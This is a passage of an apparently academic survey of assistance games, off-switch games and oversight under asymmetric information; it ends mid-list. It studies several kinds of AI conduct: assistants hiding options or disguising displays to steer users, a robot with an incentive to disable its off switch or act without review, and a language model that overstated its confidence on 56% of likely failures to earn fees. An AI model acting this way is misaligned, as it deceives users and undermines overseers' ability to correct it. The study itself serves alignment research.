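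Each removal counts as interference, since the full list contains more information about what is available. But a user who knows the assistant's policy learns from the filtered list which versions are compatible, which they could not learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. An assistant interferes at the policy level if a different policy with the same effects would have given more information to a user who knew that different policy. The CUDA assistant interferes at the level of single actions but not at the policy level.

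An assistant may also alter a display to learn what the user wants. In one example, the user picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant will later pick one for a bigger job. The user cares a lot about whether a computer runs on graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. If both computers have ordinary processors and the display is honest, the user's choice shows only which brand they prefer. The assistant can learn the more important preference by making one computer look like a graphics machine and seeing which one the user picks.

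In the paper's formal version, getting the favoured type is worth 1 now and 10 later. If the assistant starts with even odds about the stronger preference, honesty yields 1 now and an average of 5 later. The disguise yields an average of 0.5 now, because the user gets the preferred brand only by luck, and 10 later. The disguise can still work if the user knows about it, because some choices that look like this are real, so the user still has reason to answer normally.

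This is the least attractive of the three cases, because the assistant could simply ask the user. Emmons and colleagues reply that questions become a burden when there are many decisions to make. That is a fair point, but a false display has drawbacks too, and the model leaves out what happens to the user's trust when they find out.

### A summary that beats the manual

In the remaining case, neither player has private information, but the assistant withholds some information because the user makes mistakes. For example, the user has to run a command with one of two flags (option settings). The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual page gives both which flag is better and by how much. A short summary gives only which is better, so a user who reads it expects that flag to be worth 4.

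A Boltzmann-rational user choosing between options that differ by x earns x · σ(βx) on average. With β = 1:

summary: 4 · σ(4) ≈ 3.93

manual: ½ · 7 · σ(7) + ½ · 1 · σ(1) ≈ 3.50 + 0.37 ≈ 3.86

A reader who always chose correctly would earn 4 with either document. The summary's reader picks the wrong flag 1.8% of the time. The manual's reader is almost never wrong when the gap is 7 but is wrong 27% of the time when it is 1. Readers who are already right 98% of the time hardly benefit from learning that the gap is large, but they choose less carefully when they learn that it is small.

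The result depends on the shape of the curve x · σ(βx), which bends upwards while βx is below about 2.4 and downwards after that. Where it bends downwards, the user does better facing an average gap than a mixture of large and small ones. In this example, the user does better with the manual until the sharpness β reaches about 0.77, and then the summary becomes the better choice. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any single decision, a user with low enough sharpness does at least as well with the extra information, so the summary doesn't help the most error-prone users. Its advantage in this example never exceeds about 0.09, or 2% of the reward.

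In *Less Rational, More Transparent*, Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026) independently found the same effect in a problem with three possible states. Their Boltzmann user earned 3.765 when two states shared one message and 3.761 when every state had its own message.

This result may be true only of the formula, and not of people. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by noting that a manual is more complicated and easier to misread. But the formula has no term for length or difficulty, and β is the same for both documents, so in the formula a one-line note giving the exact size of the gap would do as much harm as the whole manual.

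People may well take less care over choices that matter little. If care takes effort, though, that can be sensible. The default-response model described earlier produces the same choice probabilities from a user who weighs a better response against the cost of thinking. Once that cost is subtracted, the user's payoff is

(1/κ) log Σ_a q(a) exp(κU(a))

With κ = 1 and an even default, this comes to 3.46 for the manual and 3.33 for the summary. The ranking reverses because the summary's reader thinks hard about every choice, even when little is at stake, and the original calculation doesn't count that effort. The expression is convex in the values U, so for a user with a fixed default, extra information can never lower the average net payoff. On this interpretation, the formula gives no reason to withhold information. Reading time would have to be the reason, and the summary is better if reading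 the manual reduces the payoff by at least 0.14 more than reading the summary does.

*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) gives a stronger argument for simplifying. It models a well-meaning adviser who cares only about the quality of the decision, and a reader who chooses what to ignore because attention takes effort. With two possible states, full disclosure is always best, because there is only one thing to learn. With three or more, the reader may focus on the wrong distinction, and the adviser can sometimes improve the decision by leaving that distinction out. Chen and colleagues show that AI advice can similarly lower decision quality when people choose how much costly information to gather. They contrast this with an earlier model by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, with two states and two actions, in which machine predictions never make decisions worse.

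In the main example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a teacher prepares a student for questions whose answers are true, false or uncertain. If attention takes fairly little effort, the teacher should present some clear-cut answers as uncertain. If it takes a fair amount, the teacher should make uncertain answers look more one-sided than they are. This example fits a forty-file refactor better than the flag example does, since a reviewer with an hour has to decide which files to skip. Still, the adviser ignores the reader's effort, so the better decision may take more attention than the reader would have chosen to give.

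### When nothing needs hiding

Emmons and colleagues also prove limits on when interference is necessary. Each result depends on what the user can do.

| Situation | What some optimal pair of policies avoids | What the user must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant observes nothing that the user doesn't | Interfering actions | Play optimally, which includes ignoring surplus information |
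| The assistant can send unlimited free messages | Interfering actions | Understand every message and act on it |
| Both can send unlimited free messages | Interference by actions and by policies | Also tell the assistant what they privately know, including their preferences |
| Any partially observable assistance game | Interference by policies | Know the assistant's policy and respond optimally |

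The proof for the top row starts with an optimal pair in which the assistant interferes, and replaces the interfering action with the more informative one. The user can then apply the procedure F to what they see, which discards the extra detail, and act as before. The reward is unchanged, so the interference was unnecessary. A person facing forty files cannot discard the extra detail without effort, because most of the work is finding the part that matters.

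If the assistant can send messages, it no longer needs to filter the CUDA list, because it can name the compatible versions. It still needs the disguised choice, because the user holds the missing information. Emmons and colleagues accept that real messages take time and that people and assistants will sometimes misunderstand each other. They also prove that for every positive β there is a game in which the best assistant for a Boltzmann user interferes, even though neither player has private information. None of the limits in the table covers Boltzmann users.

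### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping game to see how these incentives trade off. Each of the five products has two qualities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The user sees one quality of every product. The assistant sees the other quality for some products and can hide products from the user, who then picks from the rest by the Boltzmann rule. For any given number of hidden products, the assistant does best to hide those that score lowest on the quality the user can't see, counting that quality as 0.5 when the assistant can't see it either. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

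They first let the assistant see the qualities of two products and varied β from 0.01 to 100. At low β, when the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for the user. As β rose, hiding products wasted more of what the user knew. They then varied how many qualities the assistant could see. When it saw none, each product it hid lowered the reward. As it saw more, the best number of products to hide increased, up to a point.

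The average rewards at the extremes can be calculated exactly. A perfect chooser here always picks the visible product that scores highest on the quality they can see.

| Products hidden | Random user, assistant sees 2 | Perfect chooser, assistant sees 0 | Perfect chooser, assistant sees 2 | Perfect chooser, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
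| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

When the assistant sees two qualities, hiding one product gains less than 2% for a user who chooses well. The big gains go to users whose choices carry almost no information. But in this game the assistant cannot state what it knows, and everyone agrees on what makes a product good. An assistant that was unsure of the user's goal could hide the product the user wanted.

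### Correcting what the user believes

Reddy, Levine and Dragan, in *Assisted Perception*, also change what people see, with a different aim. Their assistant doesn't know what the user is trying to do, so it cannot steer them towards a particular action. It tries to make their beliefs about the world accurate. If b is the assistant's belief about the state and b̂_U is its prediction of what the user will believe after seeing o, it shows the observation that minimises

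KL(b(s) ‖ b̂_U(s | o))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs. To learn how a user forms beliefs, the assistant asks after each attempt what the task was. It then looks for a way of forming beliefs that would make the user's actions nearly optimal for that task.

Twelve people each tried four tasks:

| Task | The user's difficulty | What the assistant changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
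| Recognising handwritten digits | Sees one row of pixels at a time | The order of the rows | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with a random order |
| Driving game | The picture is delayed | Showed a prediction of the current picture | Significantly higher scores |
| Finding a goal on a grid | Doesn't know where some landmarks are | Mentioned only landmarks the user could place | Reached the goal significantly faster |
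| Landing a spacecraft | Seems to underestimate tilt | Exaggerated the tilt indicator | Significantly less tilt |

The study could not measure what people believed, so the displays may have helped in some way other than by changing their beliefs. In the grid and landing tasks, the assisted attempts always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although performance jumped when assistance began. Simulated users provide more direct evidence about beliefs. In a model of a house, they reached their goal every time with assistance and 73% of the time without it. Assistance also raised the typical probability they gave to their true position from about 18% to 49%.

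The exaggerated indicator in the landing task gives a false reading, but it isn't interference by Emmons and colleagues' definition, because each true tilt has its own false reading and anyone who knew the rule could recover the truth. An accurate summary of a manual does count as interference, because the reader can't recover the full manual from it. A designer who wants an honest assistant therefore needs a separate rule about honesty.

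In code review, the analogous step would be to overstate a warning that users tend to dismiss. That might work at first, but Reddy and colleagues assume that people keep forming beliefs in the same way after the assistant starts changing what they see. They report that users' adaptation tended to help in practice. In software, though, people may learn to discount inflated warnings, and a colleague who takes them literally will overreact.

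### Simplifying and steering

An assistant that is allowed to leave options out can also control what the user chooses. If it hides four of five products, the user has only one left to choose. This is dangerous even when the assistant means well, because it may be wrong about θ. For example, it might hide an old CUDA version that it considers useless but that the user needs to reproduce last year's results. The user then picks something else, and the assistant counts that choice as evidence that it was right to hide the old version.

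AI summaries can change people's attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 participants mock search results on debated health topics. An AI summary that stressed benefits or harms shifted attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Wang, Goyal and colleagues' *First Impressions* (2026), 278 people judged products from real Amazon descriptions, customer reviews and AI summaries, some of which the researchers had rewritten to reverse their tone. Summaries had more influence when they came before the reviews. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them, so asking users whether a summary influenced them is a poor test.

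A model can slant a summary without anyone intending it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the tested models changed the framing of the original text in about 15% of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5%. Those models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

Calibrated beliefs are not enough to protect the user either. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study an AI with its own agenda advising a user who knows its policy and reasons perfectly. In a version of their construction with proposals and invented numbers, three proposals in ten are good, and the user approves anything at least as likely to be good as bad. Without advice, the user rejects everything and is right 70% of the time. An AI that wants approvals endorses every good proposal and three sevenths of the bad ones. Exactly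 half of the endorsed proposals are then good, so the user approves all of them. The AI gets 60% of all proposals approved, twice as many as an honest adviser would. The user's beliefs are correct throughout, but their decisions are still right only 70% of the time, the same as without advice.

An assistant in an assistance game gains nothing from approval itself, but this protects the user only to the extent that the assistant's belief about the user's goal is accurate.

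Another reply is that human error limits manipulation. Each endorsement in that example leaves the user exactly indifferent, so a Boltzmann user would accept only half of the endorsed proposals, and the AI would have to be more selective to persuade them. Feng and colleagues prove a general version for online platforms that want a user to say yes. The less rational the user is, the more information the platform should reveal, even if it serves only its own interests. This is reassuring about random error, but the platform still hides information when that benefits it. The result also assumes that users don't lean towards either answer by default. If a user leans towards yes, the platform can mix in more bad options.

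Competition between AIs may also help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that a Boltzmann user can do nearly as well as possible by consulting several AIs with different agendas, under conditions on how their information overlaps. For example, a user could ask a second company's assistant to summarise the same refactor, though this helps less if both assistants have learned the same slant.

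Emmons and colleagues suggest the most practical reply, which is to tell users when the assistant has held something back and let them override it. The CUDA list could end with a note that six incompatible versions are hidden and a button to show them. This takes the user a few seconds and keeps nearly all the benefit of filtering. An assistant could also hide only options that would be poor choices under every goal it considers plausible. Incompatible software usually meets that standard, but a refactor that the assistant expects the user to dislike doesn't.

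A button that opens the full list helps only users who press it, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see AI summaries are less likely to follow the links beneath them. The assistant should therefore not assume that users who leave the list unopened agree with its filter. It could sometimes show the full list without being asked and check whether the user chooses something it would have hidden.

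## Deciding when to act, ask or wait for approval

So far, the assistant's proposals have mostly taken effect only if the user accepted them. Many assistants can also act without permission. A coding agent might run a command straight away, ask the user what they want, or show them the command and wait for approval. Waiting takes the user's time, and it improves the outcome only if the user's decision is better than the one the assistant would have made alone.

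### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this choice to a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
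- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational human allows the action only if U is not negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than acting or stopping, whatever the robot believes. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is 99% sure its action is good gains by waiting, because the human will stop it in the other 1% of cases.

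The proof works only if the human's decision is connected to U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0, and the robot could do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself. The robot also gains nothing by waiting for a user who approves everything unread, because it will take the same action, only later.

### When the user makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is fairly sure what it ought to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

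To study less extreme cases, they assume a Boltzmann-rational human and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. For any normal distribution,

E[U · π(U)] = μ · E[π(U)] + s² · E[π′(U)]

where π′ is the slope of π. Substituting this into the formula for Δ gives

Δ = s² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

A correction is a decision that overrules what the robot would have done alone. The |μ| term is the loss corrections would cause if they were random. The s² term is the benefit of the human being more likely to allow better actions, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

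Suppose an assistant is certain that an action is worth 2, and the user's sharpness κ is 1. The user will block the action 12% of the time, so waiting for approval loses 0.24 on average. Now suppose the assistant thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 5 or −1. Acting is still worth 2 on average, but waiting is worth about 2.35, because the user usually blocks the bad version and almost always allows the good one.

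Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and the Boltzmann rule. Their version needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the user's chance of deciding correctly in each case. This makes it easy to find the break-even point. Suppose an action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −4 otherwise. The user catches bad actions with probability c and wrongly blocks good ones with probability r, and asking costs k. Then

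acting: 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8

waiting: 0.6 × 4 × (1 − r) − 0.4 × 4 × (1 − c) − k = 0.8 + 1.6c − 2.4r − k

so waiting beats acting when

1.6c > 2.4r + k

(The printed corollary in Wängberg and colleagues' paper has a sign error that would make acting never the better choice. The formula here follows from the last line of their proof.)

Waiting for approval is worth 1.6 with a perfect judge, before subtracting any loss from asking. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw a conventional prompt caught 45% of bad requests and blocked 8% of good ones. With judges that accurate, waiting would be worth about 0.5. Anthropic's testers caught only about 14% of dangerous commands. At that rate, waiting would have negative value if they also blocked more than 9% of good commands, even if asking itself caused no loss.

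Waiting becomes less worthwhile as the assistant improves. If 95% of its actions are good, the condition for waiting becomes 0.2c > 3.8r + k. Waiting is then a net loss if the user wrongly blocks more than about 5% of good actions, even if they catch every bad one. But if the bad 5% are disasters worth −400 each, the condition is 20c > 3.8r + k, and waiting is worthwhile even if the user catches only one in seven. An assistant should therefore ask for approval only when an action could do serious damage.

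### Where the robot's uncertainty comes from

Both of these papers start with the robot's belief already in place. In Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the robot has to learn it. The human first sends a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible utility functions instead of a single estimate. It then decides whether to adopt a new recipe, keep the old one or let the human choose. The results depend on whether the human makes mistakes and whether the robot is uncertain:

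| | Robot certain of the human's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational human | Waiting is as good as anything else | Waiting is always optimal |
| Human who makes mistakes | Waiting is never optimal | It depends on the size of each |

If communication carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never waits, even for a perfectly rational human. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred to the human. An assistant that keeps only its best guess about the user's goal will likewise have no reason to wait.

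Benavoli and colleagues criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational human as someone who minimises their own utility. That model is odd, but it does not affect the break-even calculation, which needs only the two error rates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot in their model did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. When they made it more uncertain than that, it was more willing to wait, which might seem safer, but it produced less value. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

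A more serious problem is that using the formula can also lead an assistant to bypass the user. If the assistant is overconfident about the goal, or underestimates how many errors the user catches, it will act without approval in some cases where the user would have corrected it. For actions that are hard to undo, a designer could reasonably require approval regardless of the calculation. The game also leaves out other sources of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with access to such sources might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

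### When only the assistant can see the danger

The human in the off-switch game knows what the action is worth, but a user given a forty-file refactor often doesn't, and the assistant that wrote the refactor may know more about what the changes will do. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models this situation as a game in which only the user knows what they value and only the assistant knows the quality of its proposal. The assistant can go ahead or ask for review. If it asks, the user can trust it or step in and stop the action.

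In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors can detect whether the shelf bracket is about to give way. The operator on the floor can't see this, but knows how good or bad each outcome would be:

| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is broken | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
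| Item dropped | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| 30% faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| Average value | | −840 | +430 |

The operator thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the bracket is broken, so the retrieval looks worthwhile:

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

Suppose the robot finds that the bracket is broken. Asking for review reduces the payoff by 100. If the operator treats the request as a formality, they still expect a payoff of +49 from letting the robot continue, so they let it. The robot can predict this, so it goes ahead without asking. The average loss is 840, although the robot knew about the danger and the operator would have stopped it if they had known too. Tong shows that this happens whenever the operator's estimate of the hazard's probability is at most 430/1,270 (about 34%), provided that asking would have been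 worthwhile for an operator who took the request seriously.

The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The request is then a warning. An operator who receives it knows that the retrieval is worth −840 and stops it. The robot isn't sure that the operator has the values in the table. It gives that a probability of 0.5, and otherwise expects the operator to want the retrieval whatever the state of the bracket. Compared with always going ahead, the average gain to the team is

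0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

Asking is worthwhile if the robot thinks the probability that the operator would object is more than 100/840, or about 12%. The 0.30 affects the size of the gain but not the decision to ask, because the robot asks only after seeing the broken bracket.

A warning loses its value if the robot also raises false alarms. Suppose it asks about a share f of the sound shelves as well, and the operator keeps stopping the retrieval on request. Each false alarm costs 100, and half the time it also costs a good retrieval worth 430. The team's gain falls to

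96 − 0.70 × (100 + 0.5 × 430) × f = 96 − 220.5f

and disappears when f reaches about 44%. If the robot asks about every shelf, the request contains no information. The operator goes back to expecting +49 and approves everything, and the team loses 100 each time. Routine permission prompts are close to that extreme, which may be one reason why people approve nearly all of them.

Tong also describes a software version in which a coding agent finds that a refactor will cause login failures and its supervisor has no technical background. The same analysis applies, but in the model the proposal comes from a fixed policy, and the assistant can only carry it out or ask. A real assistant that found such a bug could withdraw the refactor. In the warehouse example, withdrawing would be better than asking unless the other kind of operator valued the retrieval at more than 200 despite the broken bracket.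 Asking is better when the assistant knows the consequences but seriously doubts whether the user would mind them, as when a refactor breaks a billing job that the company may be about to retire.

### Learning from repeated requests

Tong then repeats the game with the same hidden fault each time, so the operator can learn from the results even if the robot never asks. In the warehouse, one retrieval is enough. A toppled stack or a dropped item reveals the fault. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a broken bracket, so it raises the operator's estimate that the bracket is broken from 30% to 46%. This is above the 34% threshold, so the operator would step in if asked from then on. But learning this way means an average loss of 840.

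Learning takes much longer when faults are less obvious. Write η for the average evidence from one result, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes of a bad proposal and those of a good one. Let L be the distance in log-odds from the user's present belief to the threshold, and M the most that a single result can add. Tong proves that the average number of bad proposals carried out before the user crosses the threshold lies between

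L/η and (L + M)/η

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant's refactors cause faults, and would step in if that chance rose above 34%. Complaints arrive after 20% of faulty refactors and 10% of sound ones. Then L is about 1.53, η is 0.044 and M is 0.69, so the user would step in after 34 to 50 faulty refactors on average.

The assistant can speed this up by asking. Tong considers a user who always responds one round late. They let the first flagged action go ahead, then realise that the assistant asks only when something is wrong, and step in from the next round. With a discount factor γ, asking every time beats never asking if the assistant's probability that the user would object exceeds the one-round threshold divided by γ. In the warehouse with γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from about 12% to 13%. Tong does not compare this policy with letting the user learn from results,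 and the best policy for the repeated game is still unknown.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a user and an assistant who each see part of the situation. Whether the assistant should wait is simple to decide in two cases. It can always wait without losing anything if the user knows everything useful that the assistant knows. It never needs to wait if it knows everything useful that the user knows, but this should be rare in an assistance game, where only the user knows the goal.

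Between these extremes, the best policy can be to wait only some of the time. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

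| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code. Running it is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so the user approves only with version 2.0, and the overall average is 1. The best pair of policies has an average value of 7/4. The assistant runs older code without asking, because the worst result is −1, and waits when the code is newer, because the user can then prevent the crash worth −5.

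Giving the user more information can make waiting less attractive. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always wait if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the full number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking. The average reward then rises from 1 to 4/3, but the user has less control.

These results depend on what the assistant can tell the user, so they aren't a general argument for letting assistants act alone. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send everything it has observed, it is again optimal for it to always wait. In the file example, the assistant would say which type of code it has, and the user would run it only on the matching version. That earns 2 on average, more than the 7/4 from acting alone on older code. A limited channel doesn't guarantee the same result,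 since allowing the assistant one more possible message can sometimes make it wait less.

The model assumes that approval takes no time or effort, that the game lasts one round and that the user is rational. A user who has to read a long report before each decision may do worse than 2. Garber and colleagues also warn that the reward in the model may leave out some of what people value, such as the ability to stop an assistant, so the policy with the highest reward isn't necessarily the one to build.

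### Asking a question before doing the work

Sometimes the assistant can find out what the user wants before it has anything to approve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a method called REVOIR for language-model assistants that receive ambiguous requests. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes down several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight.
2. It drafts some questions and simulates how a user with each of those goals would answer.
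3. For each simulated answer, it updates the weights and estimates how good the resulting work would be.
4. It asks the best question if the expected result, minus the cost of reading and answering, is better than the expected result of acting now.

For example, suppose a user probably wants a patch (60%) but may want a refactor (40%). The right choice is worth 4 and the wrong one 0. Acting now yields 2.4 on average. A reliable answer would raise this to 4, so a question is worth asking if the burden of asking is less than 1.6. If 20% of answers are wrong, asking raises the average only to 3.2, which halves the gain to 0.8.

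The calculation changes if the user can send back the wrong work at a cost of 0.5. Acting now then yields

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (4 − 0.5) = 3.8

and a question is worth asking only if it costs less than 0.2. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier methods ignored this possibility. Many of those methods also chose questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the answer would change the work.

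They tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions in which a simulated user has one meaning in mind. With the smallest model they used, Llama-3.1-8B, the averages per conversation were:

| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Correctness (0 to 1) | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
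| Same method, but valuing certainty instead of good answers | 2.0 | 0.53 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Prompted agent that reasons before each step | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

(The first two rows use the lowest word limits that the researchers tested.)

With this model, REVOIR asked fewer questions but did not give better answers. It was also the only one of these methods that asked fewer questions when the user could correct mistakes. With two larger models and no corrections allowed, REVOIR also gave more correct answers than the prompted agents. Those agents asked very few questions when they used more reasoning, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to write the answer.

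The gains were larger on ADAPT, a simulation of household tasks in which an assistant might have to make an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about six percentage points.

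In both tasks, a program given the user's true intent played the user, so its answers and corrections generally reflected that intent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive user who sometimes gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess". The main results held, but a dismissive reply is easier to handle than a wrong one. They also asked nine people to read logged conversations and say whether they would have accepted the final answer. The simulated user had accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people rejected, so even a simulated user with the true intent may accept bad answers. The method has not yet been tested with real users.

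An assistant shouldn't expect corrections from a user who can't check its work. In the patch-or-refactor example, suppose the user notices the wrong choice only 14% of the time. Acting now is then worth about 2.6 instead of 3.8, and asking is worthwhile if the penalty for a question is below about 1.4. An assistant that expects reliable corrections would stop asking once the penalty passed 0.2, and would take the user's silence as a sign that it had guessed correctly. REVOIR could allow for this if its simulated user missed errors as often as real users do.

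### Whether the user can believe the assistant's reports

Tong's remedy works only if the assistant asks whenever it has found a hazard and not otherwise. We can reasonably expect this when the assistant and user share a reward, which is also why the human in Benavoli and colleagues' game has no reason to mislead the robot. But a commercial assistant may have learned to pursue something else, such as more use of the product.

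*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports either "high" or "low" to the user. The user then delegates the task or does it alone, which takes more effort but always works. The user doesn't know how capable the agent is or whether it is honest or strategic, and sees how well it performs only after delegating.

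They prove that, in the two-period version of this game, a strategic agent never reports honestly in equilibrium. Suppose the user believed that every report was honest. If the agent claimed high confidence and failed, the user would attribute the failure to bad luck, so the agent could claim high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without damaging its reputation. A strategic agent would do this, so the user's belief would be wrong.

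An agent that misreports its confidence usually exaggerates it, especially when it cares mostly about the next fee. Under some conditions, an agent that expects to fail can also benefit from understating its confidence, because this can persuade the user not to delegate, and the user then never sees the failure. Such understatement can happen in equilibrium only if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority.

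Arghal and colleagues tested whether a language model would behave this way by putting one in the agent's position. They gave it its true chance of success, so any false report came from the incentive and not from a poor estimate. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy.

In an invented example, this rate of exaggeration removes the whole benefit of delegating. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for the agent, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The user delegates only if success is at least 70% likely. With honest reports, the user delegates the easy tasks. If the agent claims high confidence on every easy task and on 56% of the hard ones, the tasks it claims high confidence on succeed only about 68% of the time. The user should then do everything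 alone, including the easy tasks.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reporting would destroy 68% of the gains from delegation in their game. A user who understood the agent's incentives could recover some of this loss, but 71% of it comes from information that the reports no longer contain. Even a user who understood the incentives perfectly would therefore lose nearly half of all the gains.

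The agent in the experiment had a different objective from an assistant with a shared reward, so the result doesn't show that such an assistant would misreport. It does show what is at risk if training accidentally gives an assistant the agent's objective, for example by rewarding it whenever users approve its work. If the warehouse robot did not report 56% of the broken brackets it found, the gain from its warnings would fall from 96 to about 42. The operator could not discover this from the requests alone, since every warning would still be true. Comparing accidents with the robot's sensor records would reveal the missing warnings, so the designer should store those records where the robot cannot edit them.

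## Building the user model from data and testing the assistant

Most of the worked examples so far had two possible goals and two possible answers, so an assistant could apply Bayes' rule to every combination. Real tasks have too many goals to list, and real users can edit, comment and undo as well as accept or reject. The designer therefore needs a program that predicts what a user with a given goal would do in a situation nobody has recorded. The designer can write this program by hand, train it to imitate recorded users, combine imitation with planning, or prompt a language model to play the user.

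### Writing the model by hand

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) wrote their user model by hand in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. The model user plans for both players at once, follows the plan with Boltzmann errors and sometimes says part of it aloud. A language model supplies only the probability that someone would put a given part of the plan into given words. In one puzzle, the user wants one of four coloured gems behind locked doors, and might ask for a red key when there are three. The assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it combined the request with the user's movements, compared with 0.55 from the request alone and 0.31 from the movements alone.

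A handwritten model needs no training data, and the designer can read its assumptions. This also lets the designer see an easy mistake, which is to treat the assistant's own actions as evidence of the user's goal. Because the modeled user plans for both players, an assistant that has stood still so far might conclude that the user's goal needs no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore exclude the assistant's actions from the evidence. A coding assistant has to do the same, since its decision to offer a refactor doesn't show that the user wants one.

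When this method fails, it is typically because real people don't follow its assumptions. For example, a Boltzmann rule doesn't describe users who approve commands without reading them. The method also checks every goal in turn, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say doesn't work when there are many goals.

### AssistanceZero: a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, when earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The user builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players place and break blocks. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. The goal θ is the finished house, which only the user sees. If d(s, θ) is the number of block actions still needed, each step earns

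R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

so a correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order but describes the reward this way.)

They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The assistant mostly learned that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so it did very little. Even after careful tuning, it built only 7% of the house.

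AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house
- a probability for each action the user might take next
- a probability for each action the assistant might take
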